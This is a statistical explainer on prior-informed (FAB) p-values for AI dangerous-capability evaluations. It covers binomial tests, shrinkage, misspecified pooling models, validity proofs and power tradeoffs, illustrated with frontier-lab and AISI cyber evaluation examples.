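# Prior-informed p-values for dangerous-capability tests of AI models, and their validity when the pooling model is wrong

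## Testing many AI models for dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability test gives an AI model a task that would be useful to someone trying to cause serious harm, such as breaking into a simulated company network, and records how often the model succeeds. A developer with many models and many such tasks can usually run only a few attempts at each combination. The developer already has results from related models and similar tasks, and may want to use them too. A prior-informed p-value is one way to do this. The analyst turns the related results into an expectation about the model under test (a "prior") and uses it to decide which outcomes count as strong evidence of danger. Because the expectation may be wrong, it is important to know whether the test would still produce false alarms no more often than intended.

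Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, define an evaluation as a set of tests that an auditor or laboratory builds and runs to estimate how dangerous a system is. The estimate has to inform a decision, usually whether to release or restrict a model. Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, therefore advise evaluators to start from the decision, identify the capabilities that would make a critical difference to an attacker, and fix a threshold at the design stage to avoid arguing about it after the results are in. In their running example, a system crosses the threshold if it can write code that spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time.

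A result above the threshold raises a flag. Most company policies compare test results with similar thresholds, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a review by the evaluator METR. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches an "alert threshold" gets a closer assessment and then a response plan, which usually means tighter security and limits on deployment. If the model still looks far from the critical level, Google may just revise the alert threshold.

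Flagging a model as dangerous can disrupt its development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it acted as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement-learning training, citing both the evidence about Astra and a separate security incident. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, so the flag was correct, but a false flag could have been just as disruptive. Missing a real danger is worse, but Gekker and colleagues point out that overly strict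 tests also do damage, because people stop trusting them before a real risk arrives.

### From attempts to a p-value

Suppose the threshold is 10%, and a model succeeds in 8 of 40 attempts at a task, an observed rate of 20%. But we want to know the model's true success rate, which is the share of attempts that would succeed if it made endlessly many. A model with a true rate of 10% will occasionally succeed 8 times in 40 by luck.

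The null hypothesis is the claim that a test tries to reject. Here it is that the true success rate is at or below 10%. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. A null hypothesis of the form "at or below" covers many possible rates, so the analyst computes the probability at the least favourable of them, exactly 10%. If the attempts are independent and all have the same chance of success, the number of successes X follows a binomial distribution, and

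P(X ≥ 8) = Σ C(40, x) · 0.1^x · 0.9^(40−x), summed over x = 8, …, 40, ≈ 0.042.

An analyst who tests at the 5% level flags the model, since 0.042 is below 0.05. If the true rate is 10% or less, that flag is a false alarm, also called a type I error.

A p-value is valid if, whenever the null hypothesis is true, it falls at or below any level α with probability at most α. *Smaller p-values via indirect information* (Hoff, 2019), the source of much of the theory of prior-informed p-values, deals with continuous measurements and a null hypothesis that fixes a single value. In that setting the p-value is uniformly distributed under the null hypothesis, so it falls below 0.05 exactly 5% of the time. Success counts are whole numbers, so their p-values move in jumps. Seven successes in 40 attempts give a p-value of about 0.10 and eight give 0.042, so the test at the 5% level has a false-alarm rate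 of 4.2% when the model's true success rate is at the threshold. The false-alarm rate drops quickly below the threshold, and a model with a true rate of 5% reaches eight successes in fewer than one in a thousand series of 40 attempts.

Validity only limits false alarms. A test that never flags anything is perfectly valid and useless. What it lacks is power, the probability of flagging a model that really does exceed the threshold. Power depends heavily on the number of attempts:

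| Attempts | Successes needed for a flag | Chance of a flag, true rate 10% | True rate 20% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 0.9% | 6% | 16% |
| 10 | 4 | 1.3% | 12% | 35% |
| 20 | 5 | 4.3% | 37% | 76% |
| 40 | 8 | 4.2% | 56% | 94% |
| 100 | 16 | 4.0% | 87% | over 99% |

With ten attempts, a model that succeeds at twice the threshold rate goes unflagged seven times out of eight. Some real tests are this small. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI did not set a 10% threshold for this exercise, but if it had, the p-value would have been 0.07 and the model would not have been flagged.

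The absence of a flag is weak evidence of safety. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that if a model produces harmful output on 1% of prompts, an evaluator needs 299 prompts before the chance of seeing no harm falls below 5%. For this reason, some researchers make "the model is unsafe" the null hypothesis. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which deals with automated judges that make mistakes, does this and keeps the probability of certifying an unsafe model, the type I error, below 5%. With the null hypothesis used here, a valid p-value limits the chance of flagging a harmless model, but the chance of missing a dangerous one depends on the test's power.

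The test on 8 successes in 40 is one-sided, because it checks only for rates above the threshold. A two-sided test checks for departures in both directions, commonly by doubling the smaller tail probability. Here that gives 0.084, and the model is no longer flagged. A developer worried about danger has no reason to raise an alarm over an unusually low success rate, so the one-sided test is the natural choice. However, Hoff develops prior-informed p-values mainly for two-sided tests of whether a quantity differs from zero, and results for those tests may not hold for one-sided tests.

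### Two hundred tests at once

Suppose the developer now tests 20 models on 10 tasks each, for a total of 200 tests. If every null hypothesis is true and each test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the expected number of false alarms is at most 200 × 0.05 = 10. This holds even if the tests depend on one another, because the expected number of false alarms is the sum of the tests' false-alarm rates.

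The expected number of false alarms is at most ten. If each test has 40 attempts and a model is flagged at eight or more successes, the expected number is about 8.4 when all 200 true rates are exactly 10%, and about 0.14 when they are all 5%. False alarms therefore come mainly from models close to the threshold, which are the ones a developer most wants to judge correctly.

Two standard measures describe errors over the whole set of tests. The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm. For 200 independent tests with true rates at the threshold, it is practically 100% unless the developer corrects for multiple testing. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among all flags. If 20 of the 200 model-task pairs have a true rate of 30% and the other 180 are at the threshold, the tests produce on average about 19 correct flags and 7 or 8 false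 ones, so somewhat under a third of the flags are wrong.

Correcting for many tests means demanding stronger evidence from each of them, which costs power the developer does not have.

### Borrowing from siblings

More attempts would help, but long tasks are expensive to run and hard to build. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens (fragments of text) in its network-attack experiments, and its suite of shorter cyber tasks contains only six that would take a human expert eight hours or more. Anthropic reported results on ExploitBench, a benchmark of software exploitation, from 3 trials in each of 41 environments. Three trials provide little information about one environment, but 41 environments and several models together provide a fair amount of data, so it seems wasteful to judge each model-environment pair as if it were the only one tested.

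Statisticians call results from the AI model and task under test direct data, and results from other models or tasks indirect data. To use indirect data to learn about the case under test, an analyst needs a pooling model, a statistical model of how the true success rates relate to one another (Hoff calls it a "linking model"). In the simplest case, the true rates are draws from a normal distribution, where the mean μ is the typical rate and the variance τ² describes how much the rates differ. The analyst can choose μ and τ² in advance or estimate them from the data of the many related cases. Estimating them this way is called empirical Bayes.

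Take the 8 successes in 40 again. The direct estimate is 20%, with a standard error σ of about 6 percentage points. Suppose the sibling models average μ = 8% and differ by τ = 3 points. The pooling model gives the direct estimate a weight of τ²/(τ² + σ²) = 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2 and the siblings' mean the rest:

0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 8% = 10.4%.

This is shrinkage. The estimate has moved from twice the threshold to a hair above it, without any change in what the model did. Had the siblings varied more, with τ = 12 points, the weight would have been 0.8 and the estimate 17.6%. (A normal distribution is only a rough fit for rates, which cannot go below zero. For counts, analysts often use a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, and the logic is the same.)

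*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes this partial pooling as a compromise between averaging everything together, which ignores real differences, and treating every item alone, which gives unstable estimates when samples are small. AI evaluators already use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which compared novices who had an AI model's help with novices who had only the internet, fitted both separate and partially pooled models to five laboratory tasks and selected a pooled one because it predicted held-out data better. In *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026) took their prior from public evaluations of other systems and updated it with at most 31 outcomes from the new benchmark. Their prediction error score was 24.6% lower than the score from always answering 50%, which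 is a weak baseline.

Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) make a more demanding comparison in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*. They kept only 5 of the 80 recorded trials per task for many models and used them to estimate measures of success over 60 repeated attempts. On a set of 3,600 science questions, plugging each task's raw success rate into the formulas gave an average error of 13.65 percentage points. Fitting a shared distribution of success rates first reduced the error to 1.42 points. The gain came from extrapolating beyond the observed number of attempts. For success over no more attempts than they had observed, standard unbiased estimates from the direct data were more accurate on every dataset.

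These are gains in accuracy across a collection of tasks. But a developer deciding whether to flag one model on one task needs to know the false-alarm rate for that decision, and a method that predicts well on average can still be badly wrong in particular cases.

### How the pooling model can be wrong

A pooling model is misspecified if it does not describe how the true rates are related, which can happen when one model is an outlier. Suppose a family of models has true rates around 25% on a task, differing by 3 points, except for one member with a true rate of 5%, perhaps because its training data left out the relevant material. That model succeeds in 2 of 40 attempts. With the same weights as before, its pooled estimate is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 25% = 21%. The null hypothesis is true for this model and consistent with its own results, but anyone who treats the pooled estimate as evidence will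 flag the model. An outlier in the other direction does more harm. A model that succeeds 30% of the time, in a family where the others succeed 8% of the time, gets a pooled estimate of 12.4%.

Another common error is to treat distinct clusters as one group. Suppose fifteen small models have true rates of 4% and five large ones have true rates of 20%. Their mean is 8%, the same as in the shrinkage example, but no model has a rate near 8%. With the standard error still at 6 points, pooling all twenty pulls a large model's estimate down from 20% to about 15% and pushes a small model's up from 4% to about 6%. Pooling within each cluster would avoid both shifts. Tironi and colleagues allow for clusters of tasks by fitting a mixture of up to four beta distributions and choosing the number with a standard statistical criterion. Their model still assumes that outcomes are independent given the success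 rates, which they list as a limitation.

The error most particular to AI occurs when a new generation of models performs very differently from the old one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the institute's hardest simulated network, which it built with no deliberate way in. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Both Astra models, tested with their safeguards off, solved it in every completed run, which for GPT-6.2 Astra meant 12 out of 12 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). A prior based on Sol would have put Astra's success rate near zero. Twelve successes in twelve runs outweigh almost any prior, but a smaller jump measured over three or four attempts would not.

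Adjusting the prior for the trend in AI progress helps only as long as the trend lasts. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, but the next two models it reported on, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, performed well above that trend. Capabilities can also jump between versions of the same model. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved during development) succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a cyber range that no model had completed before.

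Developers can look for outliers, clusters and breaks in their data, but with few attempts per pair they will often miss them. That makes it risky to rely on a method that is valid only if the pooling model is right.

### Three meanings of a false-alarm rate

A procedure's 5% false-alarm rate can refer to each test, the average over tests, or the whole set of tests. A wrong pooling model may affect these three rates differently.

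For each test, the statement means that if the model's true rate on the task is at or below the threshold, the probability of a flag is at most 5%, whatever the other models' true rates are. The probability refers to repeating the attempts with the true rates held fixed.

A guarantee on the average false-alarm rate across tests is much weaker than a guarantee for each test. In the earlier example of 200 tests with all null hypotheses true, suppose the ten tests of one unusual model each raise a false alarm with probability 80%, and the remaining 190 with probability 1%. The expected number of false alarms is 8 + 1.9 = 9.9, an average rate just under 5%. The procedure therefore meets a 5% average guarantee even though it flags one harmless model on about eight of its ten tests. According to Hoff, the guarantees of hierarchical and empirical Bayes methods typically hold on average across the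 quantities under study, not for each one separately. Even the average guarantee can fail when the pooling model is wrong.

For the whole set of tests, the statement is about the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate. Valid p-values for the individual tests do not control either rate by themselves, as the 200 tests showed, but procedures that control these rates usually take such p-values as input.

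A developer who may have to halt work on one particular model needs the guarantee to hold for each test. If p is the prior-informed p-value for a model and task whose true rate is at or below the threshold, then P(p ≤ α) ≤ α must hold for every α, even if the normal distribution with mean μ and variance τ² poorly describes how the true rates vary. Hoff claims this strict kind of guarantee for a family of p-values called "frequentist, assisted by Bayes", or FAB, in which the prior helps to choose the test but the guarantee on the false-alarm rate does not depend on the prior.

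## The proof that a wrong pooling model can leave false alarms unchanged

The FAB p-value grew out of John Pratt's 1963 method for shortening confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. An analyst can build one by testing every possible value at the 5% level and keeping the values that the tests do not reject. Different tests produce different intervals, all with 95% coverage.

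If the estimate is normally distributed with known standard error σ, the usual symmetric tests reject every value more than 1.96σ from the estimate, so the interval is always 3.92σ wide. Pratt showed that an analyst who expects the true value to lie near some number μ can get a shorter interval on average. The expected width of an interval is the probability of keeping a value, summed over all possible values. The analyst can therefore keep the interval short by testing each value with the 5% test most likely to reject it if the prior is right. The prior affects only the choice among 5% tests, so coverage stays at 95% even if the prior is badly wrong.

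Yu and Hoff (2016), in *Adaptive multigroup confidence intervals with constant coverage*, compared the widths of Pratt's interval and the usual one. When the prior's standard deviation is half the standard error and the estimate equals μ, Pratt's interval is 84% as wide as the usual one. When the estimate is far from μ, Pratt's interval is wider. They suggest that few people adopted the method because σ is usually unknown and somebody has to specify the prior. They solved the second problem by estimating the prior from other groups of data. Hoff later extended the idea from intervals to p-values. The FAB p-value is the smallest α for which Pratt's interval with coverage 1 − α excludes the null value.

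### The test with the best average power

Let θ be the distance of the true value from the null value, so that the null hypothesis is θ = 0. The direct data give an estimate Y of θ, normally distributed with mean θ and standard error σ. The ratio Z = Y/σ has variance 1, and its mean is 0 if the null hypothesis is true. The indirect data give a normal prior for θ with mean μ and variance τ². Because μ is also a distance from the null value, a positive μ means that the related cases lead us to expect a result above that value.

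For example, a benchmark score might have a standard error of 6 percentage points and a null value of 10%. The model under test scores 20.8%, which is 10.8 points above the null value, so Z = 1.8. The ordinary two-sided p-value is 0.072. The sibling models average 13%, and their true scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, so μ = 3 and τ = 6.

A test's power depends on θ, which nobody knows, so Hoff averages it over the prior. If θ varies according to the prior and Y varies around θ, then Y has a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² + τ². The average power of a test is the probability that it rejects when Y comes from this distribution. The problem is now to tell apart two fully specified distributions:

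- under the null hypothesis, Y is normal with mean 0 and variance σ²;
- under the prior, Y is normal with mean μ and variance σ² + τ².

For a choice between two specified distributions, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic theorem of statistics, gives the best possible test. The analyst divides the probability density of Y under the prior by its density under the null hypothesis, and rejects the null hypothesis when this ratio is above a cutoff. The cutoff is the value that the ratio exceeds with probability α if the null hypothesis is true. For these two normal distributions, twice the logarithm of the ratio is

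Y²/σ² − (Y − μ)²/(σ² + τ²) + constant,

and completing the square turns this into

[τ² / (σ²(σ² + τ²))] · (Y + μσ²/τ²)² + constant.

The factor in square brackets is positive, so the ratio is large exactly when Y + μσ²/τ² is far from zero. Dividing by σ gives the test in its simplest form. The analyst rejects when |Z + b/2| is large, where

b = 2μσ/τ².

The prior affects the test only through the number b. The sign of b shows whether the prior mean lies above or below the null value. Its size grows as the prior gets tighter or the direct data get noisier. If μ = 0, or if τ is so large that the prior is practically uninformative, b is zero or close to it and the test is the ordinary two-sided one. In the example, b = 2 × 3 × 6/36 = 1.

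The test has a close connection with shrinkage. The weighted average from the shrinkage example can be written as

pooled estimate = [τ²/(τ² + σ²)] · (Y + μσ²/τ²).

This is the quantity in the test, multiplied by a constant, so the FAB test rejects when the pooled estimate is far from the null value. Cortinovis and Caron (2024) prove a related result in *Bayes-assisted Confidence Regions*. For normal data and almost any prior, the pooled estimate is the only null value with a FAB p-value of 1.

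An analyst who takes the pooled estimate at face value trusts the prior to describe the particular model being tested. The FAB test uses the same estimate, but sets its cutoff according to how far the estimate tends to stray from the null value when the model's true score is exactly at that value. If a misleading prior pulls the estimate upwards, the cutoff moves to compensate.

### From the test to the formula

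The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a value of |Z + b/2| at least as large as the observed one. Two outcomes are equally extreme if they lie at the same distance from −b/2. The mirror image of an observed value z is therefore −z − b. If z lies above −b/2, the p-value is the probability of landing above z or below its mirror image:

p = P(Z ≥ z) + P(Z ≤ −z − b) = Φ(−z) + 1 − Φ(z + b).

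Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If z lies below −b/2 the two tails change places, and a single formula covers both cases:

p = 1 − |Φ(z + b) − Φ(−z)|.

At z = 1.8, the ordinary p-value is the probability of landing above 1.8 plus the probability of landing below −1.8. Each is 0.0359, so the p-value is 0.072. With b = 1, the lower cutoff moves to −2.8. The probability of landing below it is 0.0026, so the p-value falls to 0.0385. If the siblings had averaged 7% instead of 13%, μ would be −3 and b would be −1. The lower cutoff would then be −0.8, the probability of landing below it would be 0.212, and the p-value would rise to 0.248. The model's own results are the same in all three cases, but only the analyst with b = 1 rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level.

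The siblings' results can turn a non-significant result into a significant one, which may look suspicious. Whether this is legitimate depends on how often it happens when the null hypothesis is true.

### Why the pooling model drops out

If b is fixed before anyone sees the direct data, the p-value is at or below 0.05 exactly when Z falls outside an interval centred on −b/2. The interval's width is set so that Z falls outside it 5% of the time under the null hypothesis. Changing b moves the interval and changes its width, but this probability stays at 5%. The table gives the cutoffs for several values of b, and the power when the true value is two standard errors above or below the null value.

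| b | Reject if Z is below | or above | False alarms, low side | False alarms, high side | Power at θ = +2σ | Power at θ = −2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1.68 | 2.68 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 25% | 62% |
| 0 | −1.96 | 1.96 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 52% | 52% |
| 1 | −2.68 | 1.68 | 0.4% | 4.6% | 62% | 25% |
| 4 | −5.64 | 1.64 | almost 0% | 5.0% | 64% | 0.03% |

The two false-alarm columns add up to 5% in every row. The prior changes how that 5%, the test's α, is divided between the tails, but not the total. Hoff and Yu (2017), in *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for linear regression coefficients*, call the rule for dividing it a "spending function".

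The same argument works for any level u between 0 and 1, not just 5%. Under the null hypothesis, the p-value is at or below u with probability exactly u, whatever the value of b, so it has a uniform distribution.

In practice b is not fixed. The analyst computes it from the results of other models, and those results would come out differently if everyone ran the tests again, so b is random. Let G be its probability distribution, and suppose that b is statistically independent of Z. Then, under the null hypothesis,

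P(p ≤ u) = ∫ P(p(Z, β) ≤ u) dG(β) = ∫ u dG(β) = u.

In this line, the accuracy of the pooling model could affect the false-alarm rate only through G, the distribution of b, which depends on the true scores of the other models. If those scores fall into two clusters and the analyst has assumed a single bell curve, G differs from what the pooling model predicts. The false-alarm rate is still u, because the result for fixed b makes the probability inside the first integral equal to u for every β, and averaging a constant over any G gives that constant.

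The false-alarm rate therefore stays at 5% however wrong the pooling model is. The analyst may have assumed a normal distribution when the true one is lopsided, missed a trend, or estimated τ² badly. Even choosing b at random would not change the rate. The pooling model was used to derive the test with the best average power over the prior, so if the prior is wrong, the test no longer has the best average power.

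The proof needs independence so that Z has the same standard normal distribution at every value of β. If an analyst looked at Z first and then picked a very strong prior pointing the same way, the false-alarm rate at the 5% level would be about 10%.

The guarantee holds for each test separately, so the weaker guarantee on the average false-alarm rate also holds. *Calibrating Bayesian Inference* (2025) shows that, if the model for the direct data is correct, a procedure that is valid at every fixed value of the unknown quantities is also valid on average, whatever distribution generated those values.

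### An algorithm for a grid of models and tasks

The proof allows any pooling model, provided that b is independent of the direct data. The simplest way to ensure this is to leave out the case under test when computing b. In the example of the developer with 200 model-task pairs, suppose for now that the measurement errors of different pairs are independent. The procedure for each pair j is then as follows.

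1. Set aside the results of pair j. Compute their distance from the null value, Y_j, and divide it by the standard error σ_j to get Z_j.
2. Fit the pooling model to the other 199 pairs.
3. Use the fitted model to predict the true value for pair j. The prediction consists of a mean m_j, measured from the null value, and a variance v_j.
4. Compute b_j = 2m_jσ_j/v_j.
5. Compute p_j = 1 − |Φ(Z_j + b_j) − Φ(−Z_j)|.
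6. Put pair j back, and repeat with the next pair.

With a single normal distribution as the pooling model, m_j and v_j are the estimates of μ and τ². Suppose the other pairs average 13% and the variance of their measured scores is 72 squared points. If the standard error is 6 points, measurement error accounts for 36 of those, which leaves τ² = 36. A null value of 10% then gives b = 1, as in the worked example.

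The same steps work with more elaborate pooling models. Hoff uses a regression in which the predicted mean depends on known characteristics of each case. These could include an AI model's size or release date, and the time a human expert needs for a task. *Exact adaptive confidence intervals for small areas* (2018) extends the interval version of the method to pooling models with correlation across space or time, which would suit successive generations of AI models. Its intervals have exact coverage for each area separately, whether or not the pooling model is accurate. The analyst can use an ambitious pooling model, since a better one raises the power and a bad one cannot raise the false-alarm rate. But trying several pooling models on pair j and keeping the one with the smallest p-value would invalidate the test, because b would again depend on Z_j.

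The estimate of τ² is in the denominator of b, so b becomes very large when the estimate is close to zero. This can happen when there are only a few siblings and they look nearly identical by chance. The p-value remains valid, but it is then practically a one-sided p-value in the direction of the siblings' mean.

Fitting a complicated pooling model 200 times is tedious but feasible. Hoff describes two shortcuts. One is to divide the data into blocks and, for each case tested, fit the model only to the other cases in its block. This keeps the independence but loses some indirect information. The other is to fit the model once to all the data, including pair j. Then b_j depends slightly on Y_j, so the exact proof no longer applies.

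Each pair's results serve as direct data for its own test and as indirect data for the other 199. The 200 p-values are therefore not independent, even though each is uniformly distributed when its own null hypothesis is true. This dependence matters for methods that control errors across all 200 tests.

### What the prior can gain and what it can lose

When the prior points the right way, the FAB p-value can be close to half the ordinary one, but never less than half. The ordinary two-sided p-value is the sum of two equal tails. A helpful prior shrinks the tail on the unexpected side and leaves the other tail where it was. For positive z and b, Hoff writes the ratio as

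FAB p / ordinary p = ½ · [1 + (1 − Φ(z + b))/(1 − Φ(z))].

The fraction inside the brackets lies between 0 and 1, so the ratio lies between one half and one. At z = 1.8, the lowest p-value any prior could produce is 0.036, the ordinary one-sided p-value, and b = 1 already gives 0.0385.

When prior and data disagree, the loss has no limit. Suppose b = 4 and the result is five standard errors below the null value. The ordinary p-value is about 6 in 10 million, which almost anyone would accept as decisive. The FAB p-value is 0.16, more than 250,000 times as large. For any finite b, the FAB p-value goes to zero as the evidence grows, so enough direct data will overcome a bad prior. But with few attempts per pair, a developer may never have enough data.

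The FAB p-value can be no less than half the ordinary one, but there is no limit on how many times larger it can be. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how often each p-value is the smaller one. Hoff proves that if b is positive, the FAB p-value is smaller with probability greater than Φ(θ/σ). If the true value lies one standard error above the null value, this probability is over 84%. If it lies one standard error below, the guaranteed minimum is only 16%.

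When the null hypothesis is true (θ = 0), the theorem gives a probability of over one half that the FAB p-value is the smaller of the two, and for b = 1 this probability is about 59%. The FAB p-value is still valid because in the other 41% of cases it is larger, often by a lot, and the two effects balance so that exactly 5% of FAB p-values fall at or below 0.05.

The loss is easiest to see in an outlier. If the family of models is the one from the shrinkage example, with an average of 8% and a standard deviation of 3 points, and the null value stays at 10% and the standard error at 6 points, then μ = −2 and τ = 3, so b = −2.67. A model that scores 20% has Z = 1.67 and an ordinary p-value of 0.096. Its pooled estimate is 10.4%, close to the null value, and its FAB p-value is 0.89. Rejecting the null hypothesis on the high side at the 5% level would take a score of almost 36% with the FAB test,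 compared with about 22% with the ordinary test.

Suppose the model's true score is 30%. The ordinary test detects this 92% of the time and the FAB test 16% of the time. The FAB test's false-alarm rate is still 5%, but nearly all of that 5% comes from unusually low scores, which do not worry a developer looking for danger. A prior built from harmless siblings can therefore make the test miss a dangerous outlier, and the validity proof does not rule this out.

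The normal prior causes part of the trouble because its thin tails give large surprises almost no probability. Cortinovis and Caron show that with a normal prior, Pratt's interval grows without bound as the estimate moves away from the prior mean. With a heavier-tailed prior, the interval's width is bounded. If the tails fall off only as a power of the distance, the interval also returns to the ordinary one when the estimate is extreme.

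For tests, this means that an estimate far enough from the null value always leads to a rejection, even if the prior is centred in entirely the wrong place. A normal prior does not guarantee this. But other priors lead to other test statistics, so the analyst loses the simple formula for p and has to find the cutoffs numerically. The tradeoff seems worthwhile for a developer who worries about outliers.

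### When the standard error is unknown

So far σ has been known, which is rare. An analyst with five measurements of a model's score has to estimate the standard error from those same five numbers. The usual remedy is to replace the normal distribution with Student's t distribution, which has heavier tails to allow for the extra uncertainty. The FAB p-value adapts in the same way. If T is the estimate divided by its estimated standard error, and F is the cumulative distribution function of the t distribution, then

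p = 1 − |F(T + b) − F(−T)|.

Hoff proves that the FAB p-value is uniform under the null hypothesis for every b that is independent of T. The proof is the same as before because it requires only that the null distribution be continuous and symmetric about zero. With five measurements and T = 1.8, the ordinary p-value is 0.146. The FAB p-value is 0.098 with b = 1 and 0.307 with b = −1.

The formula for b also contains a standard error, which can come from the other models but not from the case under test, because b would then depend on T. If the value is inaccurate, the test loses some power but remains valid. The t version also does not have exactly the best average power. The exactly optimal p-value would require nested numerical integration, and Hoff recommends the simple formula unless the analyst has specific prior information about the variance that needs a more formal treatment.

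### When the estimates are correlated

Leaving out the case under test does not make the prior independent of that case's estimate if the estimate shares measurement error with the others. Suppose Y₁ and Y₂ are estimates for two models, each with variance 1, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A prior for the first model based on Y₂ would not be independent of Y₁. If the correlation is known, the analyst can remove the shared part by using Y₂ − 0.5Y₁ instead. The covariance of this quantity with Y₁ is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, so if the estimates are jointly normal, the quantity is independent of Y₁ even though Y₁ appears in its formula.

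Hoff's general version uses the covariance matrix Σ of all p estimates. To test the jth estimate, the analyst takes the jth column of Σ, which lists the covariances of Y_j with every estimate. The analyst then finds p − 1 linearly independent combinations of the estimates whose weights are orthogonal to this column, so each combination has zero covariance with Y_j. The analyst fits the pooling model to these combinations, computes b_j from the fit, and uses the p-value formula unchanged.

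In a linear regression, the design of the study determines how the estimated coefficients are correlated. Only the overall error variance is unknown, and the analyst can remove the correlation without it. Hoff and Yu split the regression data into three independent parts. They use one to estimate the coefficient under test, another to estimate the error variance, and the third to form the prior. Coverage is exact even if the true coefficients don't resemble draws from a normal distribution. The method needs more observations than predictors.

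*Tests of Linear Hypotheses using Indirect Information* (McCormack and Hoff, 2022) extends the approach to hypotheses about several coefficients at once, such as the hypothesis that all of them are zero. The standard F-test is equally sensitive to departures in all directions. The paper's test uses the other groups to predict the coefficients' likely direction and concentrates its power in that direction.

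Like the proof for a single quantity, this proof averages over the estimated prior, and it shows that the false-alarm rate is α "regardless of the validity of the linking model". It requires the data from the group under test to be independent of the prior. It also requires that, when the null hypothesis is true, the data scaled to length 1 are equally likely to point in any direction. Normal errors with a common variance satisfy this second condition, as do some heavy-tailed errors.

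With several coefficients, the prior can reduce the p-value by more than a factor of two, which is the limit for a single coefficient. McCormack and Hoff show that in an extreme version of the test, where the prior is certain about the direction, the ordinary p-value can be any multiple of the prior-informed one, large or small. Several coefficients can depart from zero in many directions, so knowing the right direction helps more than knowing which side of the null value a single coefficient is on. The test can even have useful power when a group has no more observations than coefficients, where the F-test rejects a false hypothesis no more often than a true one.

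### When normality holds only in large samples

Success rates and the logistic regression coefficients that analysts estimate from success-or-failure data are only approximately normal, though the approximation improves with more observations. Hoff covers such cases with a large-sample theorem. It requires that the distribution of the estimates become normal as the sample grows, and that the analyst have an estimate of their covariance matrix that converges to the true one. The analyst can then approximately remove the correlations between the estimates, and the distribution of the FAB p-value under the null hypothesis approaches the uniform distribution, even if the pooling model is wrong.

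As the direct data accumulate, σ shrinks, and so does b = 2μσ/τ², so for a fixed true effect the FAB p-value and the ordinary one end up the same. To get a meaningful theorem, Hoff therefore considers effects that become smaller as the sample grows, so that they remain hard to detect. Borrowing helps most when there are few direct observations, but the normal approximation is also least reliable then, and a developer with five attempts per pair cannot rely on this theorem.

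*FAB-PPI* (Cortinovis and Caron, 2025) applies the same idea to data that combine a few reliable labels with many machine predictions. For example, people might grade 100 transcripts while an automated grader handles 10,000. An existing method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), estimates the automated grader's average error by comparing its grades with people's on the same transcripts, then corrects the overall result. FAB-PPI adds a prior for that average error, concentrated near zero because graders are usually good, but with heavy tails because they sometimes fail badly. The resulting intervals are shorter than PPI's when the grader is accurate, and return to PPI's when it is not. They keep their coverage for any prior, again in large samples.

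### What the direct data must still satisfy

The proof assumes nothing about how the true values of different models relate to one another, but it does assume that, when the null hypothesis is true, Z has the distribution the analyst uses for it. In the basic version this is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1, so the estimate must be unbiased and the standard error correct. If the true standard error is 30% larger than the analyst believes, perhaps because repeated attempts at a task tend to succeed or fail together, the false-alarm rate is about 13% for the ordinary 5% test and about 12% for the FAB test with b = 1. An accurate pooling model would not correct either rate.

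Unlike the ordinary p-value, the FAB p-value requires b and Z to be independent. Whether they are depends on how the developer collected and processed the data. Leaving out the case under test ensures independence only if that case shares no measurement error with the rest, and models that attempt the same small sample of tasks may well share such error.

The null hypothesis in the exact result is also a single value, θ = 0. A developer's null hypothesis is that the true success rate is at or below the threshold, which includes every negative θ. If a model's true rate is two standard errors below the threshold, the two-sided FAB test with b = −1 rejects θ = 0 in 62% of cases. Those rejections are correct, because θ is not zero, but each would be a false alarm if the developer treated it as a warning of danger.

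## Why pooling adds no power to a single one-sided test

A developer who tests for danger wants to know whether a model's true rate is above a threshold, and doesn't need to flag an unusually low one. In a FAB test, the prior determines how the permitted 5% of false alarms is divided between high and low results. A danger flag puts the whole 5% on the high side, so the prior has no effect on the test.

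### One test is best at every dangerous rate

Take 40 attempts and a threshold of 10% again, and suppose the developer cares about just one dangerous rate, 20%. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test flags the outcomes that are most probable at a rate of 20% relative to their probability at 10%. For x successes, the ratio of the two probabilities is

(0.2/0.1)^x · (0.8/0.9)^(40−x).

Each additional success multiplies this ratio by 2.25, so the highest counts are the strongest evidence for 20%. The developer starts at 40 successes and works down to eight, because including seven would push the false-alarm rate above 5%.

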